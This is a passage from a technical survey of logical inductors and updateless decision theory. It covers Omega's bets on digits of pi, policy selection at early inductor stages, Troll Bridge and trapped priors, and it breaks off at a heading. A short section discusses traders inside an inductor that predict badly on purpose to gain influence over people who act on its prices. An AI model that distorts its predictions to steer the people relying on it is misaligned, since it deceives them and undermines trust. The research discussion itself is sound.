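Another theorem covers facts as hard as this. Suppose no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out infinitely many days on which the 2^nth digit is 1 noticeably more or less than half the time. Then the price of "the 2^nth digit is 1" on day n approaches 50 cents. If remote blocks of three decimal digits are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of the claim that such a block is 777 approaches a tenth of a cent. An agent using that price would correctly turn down the $10,000 bet on 777, which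 an agent whose prior defaults to 1/2 would find attractive.

A logical inductor is also calibrated, but in a limited sense. Among the sentences in an efficiently listed sequence that it gives a probability near 80 per cent, if the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. But it may not converge. For example, one hard-to-compute digit might decide the truth of ten sentences, the next digit 100, the next 1,000, and so on. A probability of 50 per cent is right for each sentence, yet the inductor's record will look terrible after any long run of sentences that share a truth value, so we cannot always judge such a prior by counting its successes.

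For an updateless agent, it matters just as much that the inductor learns how sentences are related. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each input but not in general. The prices of the three possible outputs for input n will add up to nearly $1 by day n, even if running the program takes far longer. If an efficient program lists pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the prices within each pair also converge. In the plain bet with the bookmaker, the inductor can therefore learn that the agent's calculation returns the true digit while still giving the digit even odds, which is impossible with a separate coin toss for every sentence.

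All these theorems describe what happens eventually. The prices converge to a limit that is coherent over PA and so, like every such prior, assigns probability 1 to the digit's correct value. No program can compute, in general, how close a given day's prices are to this limit.

Before the limit, the prices need not form a probability distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the price of "A and B" on day 17 is 12 cents, while the price of B alone is 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives A a probability of 1,200 per cent conditional on B. They cap such ratios at 1 and prove that the results still form a logical inductor, but an agent that compares policies by conditioning would be better served by a distribution that obeys the laws of probability on the day it decides.

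### Inductors that see no theorems

Garrabrant proposed universal inductors soon after the logical induction paper. At every stage, a universal inductor is a proper, computable probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each bit stands for an elementary sentence, and the probabilities of compound sentences follow from propositional logic. The sequence of distributions must be a logical inductor for an empty list of theorems, so efficient traders still bet against one another, but the inductor receives no proofs from outside.

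To turn a universal inductor into a logical inductor over PA, one assigns sentences to the bits and conditions the distribution at each stage on the theorems of PA listed so far. Conditioning the same universal inductor on the theorems of set theory instead gives a logical inductor over set theory.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit of a logical inductor gives positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if the list is infinite. Conditioning on all of PA therefore works with this limit, though it fails under algorithmic probability. The limit also gives every finite string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that algorithmic probability gives it, so it learns from ordinary data at least as well, up to a constant.

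An agent that relies on an ordinary logical inductor may want to replace its own decision procedure. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that has not yet learned a certain value but knows it will take a payoff of 10 whatever the value is. The agent might still want to commit to taking 5, much as a poker player accepts some losses to avoid giving away a hand. A Bayesian agent could solve this problem by choosing its policy without updating on the value. Universal inductors looked well suited to updateless agents because they seemed to make this possible for mathematics. A universal inductor treats theorems as evidence, just as an ordinary Bayesian agent treats the result of a coin toss. The agent could keep the unconditioned distribution as its commitment prior and let its policy depend on the theorems.

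### Garrabrant's failed attempt

Garrabrant tried to build such an agent in two parts. The first, a deductive process, computes a list of logical facts. The second chooses a policy, which specifies one bit of output, such as "pay" or "refuse", for every list the first might produce. A utility function assigns each infinite string a value that depends on only finitely many of its bits.

The strings also describe what the agent does, so they fall into groups by the policy the second part chooses. The agent calculates expected utility under the universal inductor within each group, picks the policy with the highest value, and applies it to the list of facts. Since the agent doesn't condition on that list when it compares policies, it seems to ignore what it has computed.

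Garrabrant said the proposal had many faults but focused on one that similar proposals share. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes the string it observes, and can give weight to PA, to other theories, and to strings that follow no theory. But Omega's bet requires uncertainty about the result of a computation, and the probabilities of a well-developed universal inductor already reflect the digits of pi.

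The inductor doesn't need PA for this. A short program prints all the digits of pi, so the infinite string of digits is simple and gets substantial weight. A string that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it is more complex, because its program must also specify where the change occurs. After seeing enough of the early digits, the inductor therefore gives nearly all its weight to the string that continues correctly. If each extra bit of program halves a string's weight, seven extra bits reduce the probability of the wrong digit to 1/129, which is below the break-even point of 1/101. Specifying the position is likely to take more than seven bits.

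So the agent is updateless about the theorems it receives as evidence but not about the computations that shaped the prior. *pitfalls of building udt agents* likewise finds no satisfactory theory of computational uncertainty and describes this lack as a problem for the standard conception of updateless decision theory.

### A digit at two stages

Benson-Tilsen gives an example that shows when a computed digit affects an inductor's beliefs. A universal inductor is conditioned on enough of PA's axioms to define pi and the number 10^100, which might take a thousand or so sentences. At stage 10, the probability it assigns to the 10^100th binary digit of pi being 0 will be about 50 per cent at best, since nothing has had time to compute the digit. At stage 10^100, the probability will be close to 0 or 1, depending on the actual digit.

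The agent has conditioned on the same axioms at both stages and no new theorem has arrived, but the traders have had more time to compute. A trader that has computed the digit can bet against the combination of those axioms with the wrong digit, and its bets move the price. A thin prior must avoid this drift. If Omega offers the usual bet on this digit and the digit is 0, paying is worth about $4,950 under the stage 10 probabilities and about −$100 under the stage 10^100 probabilities.

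Benson-Tilsen describes this as updating in an opaque way that nobody can query. An agent that conditions on an explicit record can go back to the original distribution or condition on a different record. But once a computation has returned 0, we can't get a reasonable answer from the inductor about what it would have believed if the result had been 1. Its prices reflect the combined orders of all its traders, and we can't tell from them which part came from that computation.

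Dividing P_n("the digit is 1 and B") by P_n("the digit is 1") still gives a number, but nothing guarantees that the number is sensible when both probabilities are tiny. Garrabrant and colleagues had some hope for such questions. They reasoned that an inductor's prices must allow for worlds where Fermat's last theorem is false until the list of theorems rules those worlds out, so the inductor's beliefs about them are probably reasonable if the proof takes a long time to appear. However, they had no theorem to this effect, and the inductor's beliefs in the limit give those worlds probability 0.

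### Traders that predict badly on purpose

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's problem considered the traders' hidden updates important for a different reason. Some traders may be programs that pursue their own goals. If people or machines act on the inductor's prices, such a trader could gain influence by predicting badly on important questions. Someone who knows this has reason to distrust the prices at finite stages, even after the inductor has learned every logical fact they know. The commenter thought the same problem affects algorithmic probability, and was more interested in solving it than in the application to decision theory.

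The logical induction criterion does not rule this out, because it stops efficient traders from making unlimited profits but not from losing their budgets. In Omega's bet, a trader would only need to push the probability of the digit 1 from 0.02 to 0.005 to change the value of paying from $102 to −$49.50. A trader with a limited budget cannot keep making losing trades forever, which is why the guarantees still hold in the limit. But an agent that fixes its policy at one stage might do so when the distortion is at its worst.

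Another participant agreed that the question about beliefs was probably more broadly useful, but still found the decision problem compelling. The participant wondered whether maximizing expected utility might be the wrong model if learning logical facts changes what an agent cares about.

### Can Omega make the inductor believe a false digit?

In May 2018, someone who had discussed the matter with Demski argued on the Alignment Forum that perhaps an advanced inductor should not try to be uncertain about the digit at all. The argument uses the limit of a universal inductor, conditioned on a long initial run of pi's binary digits. Omega bets on a much more distant digit. If that digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1, and if it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2 provided the agent would have paid on a 0.

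The limit gives the true expansion of pi positive probability, so a sufficiently long run of early digits makes the true value of the distant digit nearly certain. If that digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth about $2, so the agent adopts it. If the digit is 0, the policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses. The author calls this the best possible outcome, because the agent wins money when there is real money to win and never pays for a gain in an impossible world.

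This works only if Omega predicts that the agent would pay on a 0, and Nesov's substitution of a false digit would make the agent refuse. The author argues that such a substitution is very hard to make on a universal inductor. Some of its traders compute pi by well-known algorithms and others by algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data without decrypting it, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some report an error if anyone tampers with their calculation. One group might encode the digits in the price of a rarely traded sentence, where another trader can read them.

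Omega would have to deceive all these traders consistently. Each false result would contradict others, which Omega would also have to change, until the changes spread through all of mathematics. The author compares this to asking what an agent that uses the singular-value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, would do if matrices had no such decomposition. The question makes little sense because every matrix has one.

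Omega could still change the most obvious calculations of the digit and leave the rest alone. The agent would then do best to modify itself beforehand to pay whenever its probabilities show signs of this tampering. But this helps only if Omega simulates the agent after the modification. Omega might reason instead that in the world with a 0, the agent would learn the digit before the game began and modify itself to refuse. The agent would then get nothing, even if the digit was really 1.

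The author's main complaint is that Omega pays two inductors, A and B, differently because of how they reached their beliefs about a digit of pi, even though those beliefs are actually the same. In the example, the true digit is 1. Most of A's wealth belongs to traders that compute pi in ways Omega does not detect, while most of B's belongs to traders that Omega can alter. When Omega substitutes a 0, A remains confident of a 1 and adopts a policy of paying, so it gets the money. B becomes confident of a 0 and refuses, so it gets nothing. The author considers this unfair because an agent cannot be expected to control what it would do after someone else had given it absurd beliefs, such as that the moon was about to hit the Earth.

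This objection is strongest against agents that already know the digit when they choose a policy. An agent that had committed to paying before any of its traders computed the digit would receive the money whether it was built like A or like B, because the false digit would not affect a choice it had already made.

### Learning first and choosing a policy second

The same author also doubts that an agent must ignore as much as the usual argument suggests in order to be reflectively stable. Suppose Omega bets on a random bit, again paying $2 on a 1 and asking for $1 on a 0. Before the game, the agent may look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches Omega's bit 75 per cent of the time.

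If the agent commits to paying without looking at the auxiliary bit, it expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks first and the bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the bit is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. Looking first is therefore worth 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625 on average.

The advantage depends on Omega holding the auxiliary bit fixed when it works out what the agent would do if the main bit were different. If Omega changes both bits, the agent does better by choosing its policy without looking. The author generalizes the example by adapting the standard proof that free information never lowers expected utility, replacing actions with policies. An agent should learn everything that stays the same in Omega's hypothetical case before choosing a policy for the rest. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities,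 so it does not strictly cover logical inductors.

On this view, an agent facing Omega's bet is trying to influence the computation that Omega runs, and it need not care about impossible worlds. But the agent still has to know which facts Omega will hold fixed. For a digit of pi, it would have to separate the digit from the facts that depend on it, and the author has just argued that this cannot be done cleanly.

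### Two replies

One commenter objected that the inductor would not know the distant digit, because a logical inductor cannot predict a digit that is too far away to compute efficiently, and that the bet is meant to concern questions the agent cannot settle in advance. This is correct for any inductor that an agent could run. At every stage n, some digits are beyond the inductor's reach, and by the theorem about hard digits it should come to give them even odds. The original argument relies on the limit, which no program can compute, so it describes an agent with unlimited time to think. But Omega's offer is interesting because the agent has limited time when it commits itself and more time when it acts.

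Another commenter built a version of the bet around this difference in time, and it requires no tampering. At first, neither Omega nor the agent has enough computing power to learn anything about whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. Later, both can compute it. At the early time, Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability q. If it is odd, the agent may pay $1 or refuse.

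Here Omega doesn't know the digit either when it makes its estimate, so it can condition on the digit being odd as it would on any other unknown fact, without having to imagine a false digit. It could use a logical inductor to make the estimate. Omega also doesn't alter the agent's traders, so the comparison between A and B no longer applies.

If the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, an agent whose policy is to pay, and whom Omega predicts correctly, expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. An agent that Omega correctly expects to refuse gets nothing. Paying is the better policy whenever it raises q by more than 0.1, so Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. But an agent that judges its policies by its inductor's later prices will refuse if the digit is odd, because those prices already reflect the digit. If Omega foresees this, it will set q near 0, and the agent will miss the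 $10 when the digit is even.

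## Committing at an early stage of logical induction

An agent that judges Omega's offer by its inductor's latest prices does badly because those prices already reflect the digit. Garrabrant formalized this problem with two logical inductors, one for the agent and one for a predictor. In each round, a random process sets a bit whose value PA cannot decide. The agent's inductor learns the bit immediately. The predictor's inductor is far more powerful but learns the bit much later, so during the round it assigns each value probability 1/2. It can also predict exactly what the agent would do given each value.

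The agent takes either 5 or 10 units of utility. If the bit is 1, it also gets a bonus of 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken 5 if the bit were 0. An agent that decides by its latest beliefs always takes 10, because there is no bonus when the bit is 0, and its choice when the bit is 1 doesn't affect what it would have done if the bit were 0. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets 10 every time. If it took 5 when the bit was 0 and 10 when the bit was 1, it would get 5 in half the rounds and 110 in the other half, an average of 57.5.

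A logical inductor has no prior to go back to, but its earlier stages, from before it learned the bit, are still available. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using an early stage to choose the policy and a later stage to supply the information that the policy uses.

### How policy selection works

Let f be a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as the logarithm. In round n, the agent does the following.

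1. It runs its inductor to stage f(n).
2. It uses the prices at that stage to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a finite list, and picks the best. A policy here is a program that reads the prices of stage n and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the new prices to the chosen program, and takes the action that the program returns.

Writing m for f(n), the agent picks the program p with the highest value of

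E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy in round x is p].

Here E_m is the expectation under the stage-m prices, and x is an unspecified round. The formula uses x instead of n because n may be so large that nobody in the early market trades in sentences about it. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, stage 20 chooses a single policy for all rounds from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. Sharing a policy should do little harm, since the program can look up the actual round number when it runs.

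The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast. With a long list, the policy that looks best is often one the market has overestimated. A trader can correct this by betting against all the policies near the top, if it has time to go through them. Demski expected some rate of growth to be slow enough but did not work out which.

The agent must also explore by picking a policy at random in rare rounds. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and starts out believing that taking the $10 will cost it $10. Without exploration, it would never take the $10 and so never discover its mistake. The exploration rule refers to the early market's own prices in a way that prevents that market from predicting when the agent will explore.

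Under this scheme, the agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities from stage f(n) to work out what Omega would do if the digit were different. The inductor's beliefs about the wrong digit may be worthless by stage n, but at stage f(n) both digits are still possible. Demski argues that no single account of what would happen is correct. The same problem looks different at each level of computing power, and some of the views from early stages have most of the properties we want.

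### Omega's bet at three stages

In Omega's bet, the agent pays if the early stage gives the digit 1 a probability above 1/101 and has learned how Omega behaves. Let p be the early probability that the digit is 1. Given that the digit is 1, let r be the probability that Omega rewards an agent whose policy is to pay, and s the probability that it rewards one whose policy is to refuse. Paying is the better policy if

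10,000p(r − s) > 100(1 − p).

With perfect prediction, r is 1 and s is 0, which gives the usual break-even point of 1/101. At even odds on the digit, r has to exceed s by more than one percentage point. The table applies this to three early stages with made-up probabilities.

| Early stage | p | r | s | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned neither Omega's rule nor the digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
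| Has learned the rule but not the digit | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $4,900 | $50 |
| Has learned both | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −$90 | $0.10 |

The agent pays only in the middle row. The prior in the top row has the same fault as one that tosses a separate coin for every sentence, and the prior in the bottom row has the same fault as one that is coherent over PA.

In the plain bet with the bookmaker, the middle stage would choose a program that waits for the prices of stage n and accepts the bet only if they favor the digit 1. An agent that uses policy selection therefore pays Omega and calculates before answering the bookmaker, as an updateless agent should.

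Demski's general result is that the agent converges to paying as the rounds go on, if the coin is too hard for the market at stage f(n) to predict. How hard the coin must be depends on the traders' running time as well as on f. Demski assumes an inductor that traders with exponential running time cannot exploit, instead of the usual polynomial limit. If f(n) is log n, exponential time at stage f(n) is polynomial in n, which is enough to compute the nth digit of pi. The coin for round n would have to be harder, such as the 2^n-th digit.

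With a slower f, the agent pays on easier coins but takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that accepts bets on easy mathematical facts has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

### A weaker predictor and a careful creator

Not knowing the predictor's answer can matter as much as not knowing a digit. Suppose an agent is offered a closed box and a smaller prize beside it, and a predictor puts money in the box if it expects the agent to take only the box. The predictor has time to run an inductor only to stage g(n), while the agent can run one to stage n and work out what the predictor has done. An agent that decides by its latest beliefs will take both prizes, since the box is already full or empty. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the box empty.

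Policy selection avoids this outcome if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). The predictor can then follow the calculation that selects the policy and respond to the result. The agent selects its policy at the early stage, before it knows what is in the box, and can take this response into account. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the best policy is to always leave the smaller prize. If it fills the box whenever its confidence is at least 95 per cent, the agent can do slightly better by leaving the smaller prize only a little more than 95 per cent of the time.

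Demski also describes a creator who wants flowers planted and runs an agent only after checking that it will predictably plant them. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never have existed. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant any, so it has to choose its policy at an early stage, while it is still uncertain that it exists. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor the agent's sensory data, or axioms about the agent, from the beginning. The agent could then infer that it exists before it chooses a policy, and no choice of f would make it uncertain again.

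### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails the Troll Bridge problem with any growing f. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. Crossing for any other reason is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and being blown up is worth 0. The agent should cross, but Demski sketches a proof, based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas, that it will eventually stop crossing.

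1. Suppose that by stage f(n) the inductor has a proof that crossing yields 0.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. If f(n) is large enough, the early prices agree with the proof, so the selected policy is to stay. The agent must therefore be exploring.
3. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, so crossing yields 0.

So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing does yield 0. The agent can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove outright that crossing yields 0. From then on it crosses only when it explores. The troll blows up the bridge each time, which seems to confirm the proof.

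A slower f only delays this, because the argument about the bridge is a single proof that covers all sufficiently large n, and any f that keeps growing will reach it. If the proof turned up at stage 50 and f(n) were log₂ n, the agent might cross safely for about 10^15 rounds before it stopped. *Troll Bridge*, a longer treatment, describes the same sudden change in a simpler agent based on logical induction. Omega's bet is different because the coin can get harder from round to round, so the early stage may never catch up with it.

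The agent isn't just being cautious. *Troll Bridge* considers a related agent that gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying. It refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. One commenter thought this reasoning sane, since an agent that crosses must have trusted its own consistency, which a consistent system cannot prove. The reply compared this to chess, where a player has to work out where a move leads without assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise, the player may reject a good move merely because it looks mad.

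Policy selection shares this problem with other approaches. Eisenstat's argument applies to any agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Eisenstat originally used it against the idea that shorter proofs identify the right counterfactuals.

Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100 per cent as soon as a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad would immediately bankrupt that trader. *Passing Troll Bridge* finds that the standard algorithm has a similar weakness. Its budget rule limits only orders that could lose money. Once a proof is on the list of theorems, shares in the proved sentence can't lose money, so even a poor trader can order enough of them to overwhelm a rich one.

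The post then changes the rule so that a trader's wealth also limits the number of shares it can trade, and adds a rich trader that buys shares to support the price of a safe crossing. With payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing and 0.5 for staying, this trader starts buying when the expected value of crossing falls below 0.51, and is willing to spend all its money by the time the value reaches 0.505. Other traders can push the value lower only by selling this trader shares that usually turn out to be worth more than it paid. If the trader starts rich enough, it will probably never run out of money, and the agent will keep crossing.

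This result relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal wealth and on the assumption that proofs about past crossings arrive in an unbiased order. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, although the post argues that it keeps all the good properties proved for logical inductors. It crosses the bridge because its designer gives the right trader a very large initial wealth. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* still describes Troll Bridge as "real and concerning".

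### Beliefs that depend on the first traders

The logical induction criterion places no constraint on the beliefs of any particular early stage. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Their example is to set every price on day 23 to zero. The inductor recovers afterward, but an agent that chose its policy on day 23 would have had no basis for preferring one policy to another. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, the agent would rely on day 23's prices for more than eight million rounds, from 8,388,608 to 16,777,215. A slower-growing f would prolong this, because the agent would use each early stage for more rounds. The agent also can't wait until its beliefs have settled, because no program can determine, in general, how close a day's prices are to their limit.

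The standard algorithm would not set every price to zero without a reason, but its early prices still depend on the order in which it lists its traders, and the theory does not determine that order. On day 10 there are ten traders, and the first has 512 times the weight of the tenth.

For example, suppose that on day 10 only two traders deal in the sentence "the digit is 1", and their budgets don't limit them. At a price of p, one orders 0.5 − p shares, which pulls the price toward 50 cents. The other orders −p shares, so it sells at any price above zero. If the trader that pulls toward 50 cents is first on the list and the seller is tenth, the price is about 49.9 cents and paying Omega is worth about $4,940. If they swap places, the price is about a tenth of a cent, paying is worth about −$90, and the agent refuses. Both lists produce a logical inductor, and both inductors' prices for sufficiently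 hard digits will eventually settle near 50 cents, but the agent may have chosen its policy long before then.

### Questions the early stage never considered

An early market also lacks reliable probabilities for most of the questions a later agent might ask. According to *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, an inductor that predicts a sequence of bits will tend to have decent probabilities by day n for a polynomial number of early bits, and for some later ones that follow an easily computed pattern, but its beliefs about the rest may be garbage. Demski avoids some of these questions by averaging over an unspecified round. The UDT1.01 post instead proposes an inductor that can compute, when asked, what it would have believed at an early stage.

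Answering takes computing time, during which the agent might work out the digit. Like Benson-Tilsen, the post would prevent this by tying the time allowed to the length of the question. In the post, the time is directly proportional to the length. The agent would therefore pay Omega in a bet on the trillionth digit of pi. It would refuse to pay in a bet on the third digit of pi, or on the 206,892,346th bit of a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1.

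Oddly, the agent's decision depends on how Omega phrases the offer. If Omega identifies the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" and so on up to a billion, the agent has time to compute the digit while it listens, and it keeps its money.

An ordinary inductor can't answer such questions one at a time, because each price may depend on every other price. The post sorts sentences by length into infinitely many levels, with the shortest at the bottom. The price of a sentence can depend only on prices from the same level or lower ones, on the same day or earlier. Traders move money from lower levels to higher ones and may leave some at each level. The agent can then find any one price by solving finitely many problems of finite size.

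The restriction prevents traders from correcting the price of a short sentence by comparing it with the prices of longer ones. For example, they can't fully enforce the principle that today's estimate of a policy's expected utility should equal today's expectation of tomorrow's estimate. So the agent might realize something important while answering a detailed question and be unable to use it to revise its general estimate.

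Prices on very high floors also remain unreliable. A trader with limited money can't spend much on every floor, so it has almost nothing left beyond some height, where a more patient trader can set absurd prices. The post claims with fair confidence that for any constant c, sentences of length up to cn will eventually have sensible prices on day n. For much longer sentences, sensible prices may appear only on rare days. The post concludes that an agent in the very distant future should ignore the earliest stages, which will have garbage beliefs about its situation, and consult a later one. However, the later stage may have computed more digits.

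### The dispute over f

Demski called policy selection a "dirty hack", though one that solves more problems at once than any other such hack. The stage chosen must be late enough for the agent to have sensible beliefs but early enough that it doesn't yet know the facts it should be updateless about, and the scheme doesn't specify which stage that is. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for offers like Omega's at the beginning and immediately decide how to respond. Demski answered that the initial beliefs would be too poor to recognize such offers. Demski also doubted that information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore, since an agent may want to respond to the same fact differently in different problems.

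In a much later comment, Richard Ngo suggested applying the method to itself. An inductor run to stage f(f(n)) would decide how to use stage f(n), which would decide how to use stage n. Ngo proposed this only for large n, and n would have to be very large. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down and n is 1,000,000, then f(n) is 19 and f(f(n)) is only 4. The standard algorithm uses four traders at stage 4, so those four would control everything that followed.

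Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An agent that is too updateless might hand over control to beings we don't think exist, while one that updates too much might lose the benefits of cooperating with distant agents that reason as it does.

Martín Soto agreed that additional levels could help in particular cases, but argued that they do not remove the underlying difficulty. Each level gives more protection against learning something harmful, but leaves more to a very early stage that may make silly decisions. In Soto's view, an early market is chaotic because it has updated on too little, and the knowledge Demski wants to avoid comes from updating on too much. Finding the right point between the two requires already knowing which information to use. That takes either a lucky prior or long thought, which brings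 in the unwanted information. Soto concluded that the general problem is "fundamentally unsolvable" and that researchers should study which choices of f work well in the situations we actually face.

Soto's argument shows that no rule for choosing a stage works perfectly on every problem, but a rule could still work on a limited class. If Omega bets only on digits that are far harder to compute than the rules of the game, many early stages will work. The approach can fail when the digit is easy to compute and the rules are hard. Suppose the inductor's prices reflect the digit by stage 20 but don't reflect how Omega's payments depend on the agent's policy until stage 30. The agent needs a prior that reflects how the payments work but not what the digit is. No stage of this inductor provides one, so no choice of f can help.

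A logical inductor that could focus on chosen questions might learn Omega's rules before other facts. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm has no obvious mechanism for this, so a designer who wants it to learn those rules before the agent commits has to run the whole market for longer.

Christiano thought policy selection looked very close to Dai's UDT2, and Demski knew of no problem that policy selection should get right and UDT2 should get wrong. Demski thought the advantage of policy selection was its precise definition. It is also only "mostly updateless", and f sets how updateless it is. But the definition is precise only because someone outside the agent supplies f, whereas Dai wanted the agent to choose its own thinking time.

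### A policy fixed once

Because f keeps growing, the agent does update, though slowly. Suppose the market learns the millionth digit of pi at stage 30, and Omega offers a bet on this digit in many rounds. If f(n) is log₂ n, the agent pays in rounds before about the billionth and refuses afterward. If the agent in an early round cared about its later self's winnings, it would want that self to keep paying. In Demski's setup it doesn't want this, but only because each round's agent cares about that round alone.

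To examine reflective stability, Demski considers a problem in which the agent acts many times. An early stage chooses one policy for the whole series, and the policy receives new observations and later inductor prices. Demski expects that such a policy would usually have no reason to replace itself with another program that runs about as fast, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other program would do and then do the same. A proof would need to limit how long policies may run, and to exclude changes that only make the code more efficient and cases where Omega pays the agent to modify itself.

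Even with a proof, this would be a weak kind of stability. The agent keeps its policy because it never reconsiders the choice, much as an agent with a small prior keeps beliefs that nobody refines. A good policy might search for better policies and imitate them, but the early stage is not guaranteed to choose such a policy. It could choose a program that ignores everything the inductor learns later. Demski wanted an agent that can keep thinking about which policy to follow and still approve of its own way of deciding, but thought policy selection was unlikely to produce one.

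Later work on stability starts from stronger assumptions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results about when agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, including agents that follow several versions of updateless decision theory. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes their theorem as requiring a coherent prior and logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Such an agent would know the digit before it chose a policy, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that commits at an early stage. The same work tries to replace omniscience with a condition on the agent's inductor, and another of the theorem's assumptions with a weaker one whose error vanishes on average as the agent keeps learning. But the agent cannot infer from this long-run average how good its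 beliefs are at the stage where it commits.

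## Revising or bargaining over a bad prior

Any of these constructions can give an agent a commitment prior that it later has reason to regret. The prior may depend on the order of a list of traders or the length of a proof, and an updateless agent keeps acting on it even after learning that it was bad. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) treats this as a general drawback of full commitment.

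### Trapped by an early commitment

Soto's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. A driver who swerves whenever the other dares will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will dare and win. Each driver therefore gains by being the first to commit to daring, perhaps before thinking much about the other, because further thought might reveal a reason to swerve. If each driver's prior assigns a high probability to the other swerving, both commit to daring and crash. Each commitment had the highest expected utility under its driver's prior, so backing out never looks better under either prior. Soto calls such priors trapped.

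Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that an updateless agent need not fear information, because its policy can use whatever it learns. Soto agreed, and accepted that an agent that only wants to maximize expected utility under its prior should be updateless. But the prior also determines which later facts the agent's actions will depend on, and those can be the wrong facts. Another commenter was surprised that a stable agent could do predictably badly. Soto answered that the failure is not predictable from the agent's own prior, which is the only standard the agent uses.

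Soto compares the updateless agent to a gambler who maximizes expected wealth. When offered double-or-nothing bets with a 60 per cent chance of winning, this gambler stakes everything each time and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. A more cautious gambler stakes only part of the money and survives longer. Agents that update may outlast updateless ones for a similar reason, though Soto adds that they might also lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit them.

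To avoid the problem, one commenter proposed an agent that updates on all computations and stays updateless only about observations. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking and needs no prior over mathematics beyond its current beliefs. It pays Omega when the bet is on a coin but refuses when it is on a digit of pi. The commenter accepted this loss because bets on digits should be rare, and suggested that an agent expecting one could commit itself by building another agent. Soto replied that bargaining between agents that reason about each other can have the same structure as Omega's bet, and that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much.

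### Revising the prior when new possibilities appear

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents whose priors leave out a possibility. A closed-minded agent that discovers the possibility ignores it and keeps its plan. An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, then follows whichever policy still available to it is best under the new prior. Conditioning, by contrast, can't give weight to a possibility the old prior left out.

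The example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor dares only if it foresees that Alice would swerve in response, so if she always dares, it swerves and she gets 0. She gets −1 if she swerves in response to a dare, and −10 if they crash. Alice knows only of this kind of predictor, so she plans to always dare. Then she sees the predictor dare and realizes that it might be a "crazy" one that dares whatever she does.

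Let c be the probability of a crazy predictor in Alice's revised prior. Always daring is worth −10c, and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she gives the two kinds of predictor equal probability, always daring is worth −5 and she swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice would crash into a crazy predictor.

However, a normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that a dare will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares too, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got under her old policy. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality, because the agent would otherwise have to follow a policy that it now considers bad. They do not settle when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded.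 It might do so, for example, because other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict.

They also leave open how to set priors over mathematics and whether to revise them on logical evidence. This matters in Omega's bet. An agent that proves that the digit is 0 has not thought of a new possibility, since it considered both digits from the start. If only new possibilities call for a revision, the agent still pays. But if it asks what prior it should have had, given everything it now knows, it might conclude that it should have given the digit 1 probability 0. To rule out this conclusion, the agent needs a separate account of what it was reasonable to believe about the digit before computing it.

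### Lizard World

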